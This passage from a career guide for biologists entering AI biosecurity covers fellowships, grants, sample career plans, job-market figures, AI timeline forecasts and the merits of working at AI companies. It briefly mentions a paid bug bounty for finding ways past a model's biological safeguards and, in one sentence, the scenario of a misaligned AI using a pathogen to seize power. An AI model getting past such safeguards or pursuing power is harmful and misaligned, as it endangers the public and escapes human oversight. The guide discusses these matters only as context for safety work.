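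| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | None as of April 2025 | Undergraduates to mid-career professionals | Recruits in rounds | SPAR |
| Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000, plus help with housing | Anyone 18 or over | First round over | Pivotal |
| Horizon, junior | 6 months, think tanks only | $78,000 base salary | Usually under 3 years' work and no PhD | 2027 applications closed 30 August | Binghamton University |
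| Horizon, fellow or senior | 12 months, may renew | $130,000, or $190,000 and up | PhD or 3 years' work; 12 years for senior | 2027 applications closed 30 August | Binghamton University |
| AAAS policy fellowships | 1 year, renewable | Not shown | US citizens with a doctorate | Annual deadline of 1 November | US State Department |
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | 1 year, part-time | Not shown | Graduate degree, current doctoral study or 3 years' relevant work | 2027 applications closed 30 September; results due by end of December | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |

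A biologist who starts looking in December has missed most of the 2027 deadlines but can still take a course, begin a project or apply for a grant.

### Paid expert work

Occasional paid work on evaluations lets a scientist try the field without leaving her job, but employers rarely advertise it. One exception was OpenAI's biology "bug bounty" of 2026, which paid people who found ways past a model's protections. OpenAI accepted applications from April to June from people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity, according to a listing on Granted AI. Participants signed non-disclosure agreements covering their prompts and findings, so they could not use the results as a public work sample. A scientist who wants a portfolio should ask what she can share before agreeing to confidential testing.

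### Grants for changing career

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving offers *Career development and transition funding* to people at any career stage and in any country. It will pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study or a few months of exploration. One of its examples is a computational biologist who spends four months learning how DNA orders are screened. People can apply at any time of year with a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and they usually hear back within six weeks. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which it expected to do for several weeks, but it still makes the final decision.

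BlueDot Impact also offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on their move. The 84 awarded so far average about $63,000. BlueDot looks for evidence of recent action, such as research or policy writing, but does not require a background in AI safety. It cannot send money to some countries, including India and China. Its smaller Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000, with a decision in about five days. BlueDot has made 1,362 of these, averaging a little over $3,000.

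The two funders differ on degrees. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or PhD because it thinks few people need one to start useful work quickly. That makes sense for a scientist who already has a doctorate or someone who wants to organise projects. A new graduate who hopes to become a virologist at Google DeepMind or the AI Security Institute will probably need a PhD.

The advisers, trainers and funders in this field also depend on one another. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot's course and Coefficient Giving's grants. Coefficient Giving refers applicants to 80,000 Hours' list of careers and agreed to fund a full-time post at the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Their agreement about the best routes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent organisations would be.

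### Two people who made the move

Bryce Cai studied chemistry and mathematics, then co-founded a start-up in 2021 that made computational biology tools easier to use. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career and decided to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave him a grant to cover three to six months of living costs. He planned to use it for introductory projects in technical AI safety, such as studying the inner workings of models, but SecureBio offered him an internship, which he took instead. There he used his earlier experience to build a test of how well AI agents can design proteins with biological software, and SecureBio then hired him full-time. Cai estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant.

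Grace Braithwaite left her job as a doctor in Britain's National Health Service to work in operations at Meridian, a shared workspace in Cambridge, and co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in November 2023. For two years the Hub was a side project with a reading group, a speaker series and a conference. By late 2025 its organisers had more ideas than time to pursue them, and Coefficient Giving funded Braithwaite to run it full-time. She gives much of the credit to a weekly working group she joined when she had only just heard of biosecurity. Her first full-time biosecurity job was building up the field, so her example offers little evidence of how a doctor would get hired to evaluate AI models.

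Neither of them retrained as a machine-learning researcher. Judging by his profile, RAND's Jeffrey Lee did not either; he entered the field through policy fellowships. But funders and employers choose which stories to publish, and people who tried similar routes and failed seldom write about their experience.

### Three example plans

These plans are illustrations. The people are invented, and each plan starts in December 2026.

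A virology postdoc with six years of laboratory work but no experience of testing AI should learn how developers train and test language models, how prompting changes an answer, and enough Python to put the same questions to several models. BlueDot's six-day course would cover the wider biosecurity background. For a project, she could write twenty questions about routine cell-culture failures, have two colleagues mark the models' answers separately, and report where her colleagues disagreed and why. She should use only harmless procedures and show the draft to someone experienced in biosecurity before publishing it. A Rapid Grant could pay for her colleagues' time and the computing.

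The first fellowship she applies for should be the next MATS biosecurity round, under a mentor who works on evaluations. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so she shouldn't have to wait long. She may not need a fellowship at all, so she should also apply directly for any virologist post that requires familiarity with AI but not a research record in it.

**A public-health epidemiologist** with eight years at an American state health department should learn what AI adds to metagenomic sequencing and how evaluators measure whether a chatbot helps a novice. As a work sample, she could write a four-page memo, with a simple model attached, on how many false alarms a health department has the staff to investigate. Suppose a wastewater programme sequences 200 samples a week and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each false alarm takes six staff-days to investigate, the roughly ten a year would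 use about sixty staff-days. She could then estimate how far AI would have to cut the error rate to justify its cost. The memo would show an employer that she can handle uncertainty and write for officials.

She should apply first to Horizon, where her experience would put her at the $130,000 level. She should have the memo ready before the next call for applications, as the last one closed in August. If she has a doctorate and US citizenship, she can also apply to AAAS by 1 November. Working with a MATS mentor on modelling would be a good alternative, since that mentor's project accepts statistical modelling in place of Python.

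**A new biology graduate** has a bachelor's degree, one summer in a laboratory and little money. He should take the six-week version of BlueDot's course while working, and learn basic Python and how AI agents use software. For his piece of work, he could run a smaller test similar to Cai's, asking an agent to assemble the genome of a harmless bacterium from public data, then recording every step where it went wrong and whether it detected the error.

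SPAR is the best place for him to apply first, because it doesn't require research experience and he can keep his job. He should pick a project that calls for a skill he has and avoid the most popular projects. If that goes well, he could apply to Pivotal or the AIxBio fellowship when they next recruit, or to Horizon as a junior fellow. He should put off deciding about a PhD until he knows whether he prefers laboratory science, policy or building tests.

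## How hard is the move, and is it the best use of a biology background?

The move is hardest for new graduates, because the field offers plenty of short projects but few first jobs. Virologists and epidemiologists with several years' experience have a better chance, and AI biosecurity is probably a better use of that experience than retraining for another branch of AI safety. The choice between AI work and physical defences, such as masks and disease surveillance, is much closer.

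### Many projects, few first jobs

One person came across biosecurity in 2023 with an interest in policy and almost no biology. In an EA Forum post about young people in the field, they wrote that courses, reading lists and research fellowships of 8 to 12 weeks were easy to find, but full-time jobs were not. The more selective fellowships are mostly for people with a graduate degree or several years' work experience, and staff at the small non-profits that students admire are too busy to train anyone. A microbiologist with a PhD or a former congressional aide can do useful work for these employers sooner than a beginner can.

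The author mainly objects to the advice students get. Mentors tell them not to waste time on another degree, yet many people in senior posts have one. The author would rather mentors admitted that the most reliable route may be five years on a PhD, three years working in Congress or a decade in engineering. Students who hear otherwise can drift from one research assistantship to the next.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours doubted that biosecurity employers favour experience as much as the post suggests, and gave the number of biosecurity roles its job board listed at each level in 2025.

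| Experience tag | Roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 32 | 11% |
| Entry level or junior | 12 | 4% |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 | 24% |
| Junior or mid | 31 | 11% |
| Mid (5–9 years) | 73 | 25% |
| Mid or senior | 20 | 7% |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 | 14% |
| Several levels | 10 | 3% |
| All | 287 | |

Of the 287 roles, 144 (50 percent) were open at entry or junior level, and 40 (14 percent) were only for senior people. New graduates have fewer options, because "junior" here means one to four years' experience. Only 44 roles (15 percent) were tagged as entry-level, though some of the ten that covered several levels may also have been open to new graduates.

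A tag also doesn't show who got the job. If people with eight years' experience apply for a junior job, the employer may well hire one of them. The post's author replied that many full-time roles tagged as junior also accepted senior candidates or asked for a master's or PhD, and that other listings were part-time projects or calls for expressions of interest. They thought a young person without a PhD would struggle to find more than five to ten entry-level positions worth applying for. The 80,000 Hours employee had already acknowledged that the board misses some roles and reflects the organisation's own values.

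These counts cover all of biosecurity, so they are an even weaker guide to AI work, where the share open to beginners is probably smaller. Even RAND's residency was closed to new graduates with only a bachelor's degree. But the wait may be shorter than the post suggests. A SecureBio employee commented that the organisation had hired mostly senior people but was looking for a bioinformatics engineer with two years' experience and no further degree.

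### A field that is short of people

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* is much more optimistic. Its author, who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism but was writing in a personal capacity, uses "agentic" to describe people who start things without waiting for permission. The post estimates that about 160 people work full-time on the worst biological risks, including engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. The author thinks the main constraint is a lack of people, and that new people don't need a background in biology.

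Both authors could be right, because a field can have more work than paid jobs. The optimistic author is looking for founders, organisers and people who know government or supply chains, and accepts that the community is geared towards mid-career and senior professionals. The post's suggestions for students include hosting events, starting campus groups and persuading older people to change career. These may be useful, but few of them pay. The author also helped to launch several mentored research programmes and found that the scarcest resource was mentors' time. Experienced recruits can help with mentoring, but beginners need it themselves at first.

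A group of 160 people could hardly have created 287 job-board vacancies in a year, so most of those roles were probably in broader biosecurity work. The post also leaves AI biosecurity to be covered separately, so it is weak evidence that a biologist without experience could get a job testing AI models.

### Is there time for a long training?

Five to ten years is a long time to prepare for a job that depends on the state of AI. In November 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts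 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A graduate who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032. On this forecast, there is roughly an even chance that AI overtakes the top experts in her field during her first term. If she gives the forecast half weight and assumes the chance is otherwise zero, the risk is still about one in four.

The forecast rests heavily on one estimate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any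 would overturn the main conclusion. Their forecast changed a lot in three months and could change again. However, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had all expected slower progress.

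In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If this view is right, health agencies and evaluators could still need people with doctorates in 2032.

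On balance, someone close to finishing a relevant PhD should finish it, since several employers ask for one and there is little left to do. Starting one only to qualify for AI biosecurity work looks like a poor bet. A graduate who wants the degree for other reasons can reduce the risk by choosing a laboratory where the first year's work, such as pathogen sequencing, would already be useful. Otherwise, two years working in a laboratory or a health department would be less risky than a PhD if the forecast is right.

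Short timelines don't make the short route easier, though. An employer who needs a virologist next spring won't accept a novice just because AI is advancing quickly. Short timelines improve the position only of people who already have the experience, and give them a reason to move soon.

### Does better AI make biologists less useful?

The best models now outscore every expert who took SecureBio's virology test, which makes some of a biologist's work easier to replace. Models can draft troubleshooting questions and apply a marking scheme, so evaluators may need fewer virologists to write and mark quizzes.

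When a model and an expert disagree about why a cell culture failed, somebody has to run the culture to find out. As written tests become worse at distinguishing models from experts, evaluators have more reason to use laboratory studies, which need experienced scientists to design and run them. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Deciding what a biological evaluation should measure is similarly open-ended, though those tests did not cover biology.

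Experts also matter as test subjects. Richard Moulange, who has a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning and works on AI-biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that AI might help even a state to build something worse than nature has produced. He argues that people who already have some skill pose the greater danger, but that evaluators have focused too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. By his account, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave PhD-level scientists little help, Claude 4 Opus gave them a meaningful amount, and Claude 4.5 Opus brought them close to a critical threshold that the company had set in advance. To repeat such studies, a company has to recruit scientists with PhDs and set tasks that challenge them.

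Over the next year or two, better AI will probably make laboratory judgement more valuable and factual knowledge about viruses less so. If AI comes to beat top experts at virtually everything, it will also design better evaluations than a biologist can. Bench work would remain, and governments might still want someone with no stake in the AI company to vouch for the results, but few biologists should plan a career around either.

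### Three uses of the same background

A biologist can work on AI biosecurity, on biosecurity that has little to do with AI, or on other AI safety problems such as alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and governance.

80,000 Hours ranks AI safety above biological risk because it thinks biological catastrophes are less likely to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and that AI is more likely to shape the long-term future. However, it considers biological risk less speculative and easier to make progress on. It also makes an exception for people with a comparative advantage in biosecurity, such as a background in biology, physical engineering or entrepreneurship. AI biosecurity doesn't fit neatly into one of its categories. In September 2026, its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed engineered pandemics among its core problems and catastrophic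 AI misuse among its emerging priorities.

The exception covers most of the biologists who might consider this move. Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's quick takes*, put the existential risk from AI at about 20 to 30 percent and from biology at about 1 to 3 percent, which makes AI risk about 7 to 30 times as large. These rough figures suggest that biosecurity is the better choice only for someone who could remove a share of the biological risk at least 7 to 30 times as large as the share of AI risk she could remove.

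Moving into biosecurity sounds demanding, but Cotra thought that a number of generalists should switch to it from AI, because it is more neglected and has more straightforward work to do. A virologist has a stronger case for biosecurity than a generalist, because she could be useful on a biological evaluation within weeks but might contribute almost nothing to alignment in her first two years.

The numbers are shaky. Cotra said that biosecurity was not her field and that she relied largely on a colleague for the biological estimate. She guessed that it includes people misusing AI to make weapons but leaves out a misaligned AI using a pathogen to take power, which makes biosecurity look less important than it is. One person replied that comparing extinction risks ignores the value of making a future with AI go well, and that counting this value would favour AI work. Another saw little evidence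 that biology poses an existential risk, and someone responded with the example of mirror life.

Unlike work on AI models, physical defences such as good respirators protect people whether a pathogen came from an animal market, a hostile state or an AI system. They would also remain useful if companies stopped hiring biologists to test models. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI. SecureBio's head of AI research has said that the team expects AI to speed up the design and use of biological weapons well before it delivers adequate countermeasures. That is a reason both to restrict dangerous help from AI now and to build protection that works against pathogens nobody has identified.

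The best choice depends on the biologist's background. 80,000 Hours thinks biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders and operations staff than AI safety, because much of the remaining work is manufacturing and deployment. An epidemiologist who has run a surveillance programme may therefore do more good by expanding wastewater sequencing than by advising an AI company. A virologist who has spent ten years working out why experiments fail has a rarer skill to offer a group that evaluates AI models, and might add little to mask manufacturing. Alignment makes sense mainly for biologists who already program well and would enjoy the work for its own sake. Governance is easier to enter, but knowledge of viruses helps with only part of the work.

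### Do biosecurity posts lead to other AI safety work?

There is little evidence on how often biologists who enter this work later move into alignment or general AI governance. None of the fellowships or employers that recruit them seems to publish a count. The placement figures from MATS and Horizon cover people from many subjects, so they don't show how often biologists make this move. Bryce Cai moved in the other direction, from a plan to study technical AI safety to a job at SecureBio.

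Skills from AI biosecurity work should partly transfer to other AI safety work. Someone who has designed a fair test of whether a model can troubleshoot an experiment understands contaminated test data, weak baselines and the effect of prompting, which also matter when testing a model for deception or hacking. 80,000 Hours recommends policy and communications roles to people who want to hedge their bets, because these roles often span several problems. A policy adviser on AI and biology could plausibly move to broader AI policy. A bench scientist who spends three years on pathogen evaluations would need to do more to show they could work in another area. Anyone who sees biosecurity as a way into alignment would benefit from asking a prospective employer whether its biologists work with the other safety teams, and where the last few biologists to leave went next.

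### Inside or outside an AI company

One reason to join an AI company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), is that staff can use stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders. They also work alongside the people who decide how to release a model. A biologist who finds a weakness in a filter may be able to get it fixed the same week. The article also rates these companies among the best places to learn about AI and make contacts, and suggests that a responsible company can influence its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each created a safety framework in the year after Anthropic published its policy for matching safeguards to capabilities.

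Defenders of Anthropic add that its withdrawal would achieve little, because less cautious rivals would welcome it and carry on. Some people who are deeply worried about AI have accepted this reasoning. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a job researching AI risk at a philanthropic funder to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He supports restraint in AI development but thought the new job might be the most useful one open to him.

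The main argument against working at these companies is that most jobs there help them build more powerful AI sooner. 80,000 Hours considers this a strong objection but thinks it applies less to roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk. Work on biological safeguards mostly fits that description, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't make the next model more capable. However, the person who builds the safeguards that OpenAI's rules require also makes it possible to release the model. Whether that is good depends on the model's other dangers, which a biologist may not be able to judge.

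80,000 Hours considers "somebody else would take the job anyway" a weak argument, because a company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, her skill makes the harm worse.

Two Anthropic researchers left over these concerns within a few weeks of each other in 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation on 9 September because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that the public could not tell if one of them lost control of its systems. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible. He wrote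 that his former colleagues mostly want to do what is right but feel trapped in a race. Neither objection was specifically about biology, but both bear on whether a biologist should work for an AI company.

Money and company culture can also affect a person's judgement. Pay often includes shares, so a safety employee could lose money if her findings delay a product. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was taking shares at all when his job would include judging whether the model was safe. The career advice could be biased in a similar way. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement from which 80,000 Hours grew is too close to the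 companies. The advice may still be right, but an applicant should also talk to someone who has turned down or left such a job.

Biologists can do much of the same work at a government institute or an independent evaluator without these conflicts, though often for lower pay and with only the access that companies allow. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who has worked for an AI company, especially if she still holds its shares. Benton's move shows that it is possible to go from a company to one of these organisations, but someone who is undecided keeps more options open by working outside the companies first. If she does join a company, she should settle beforehand whether she may publish or criticise it after leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.
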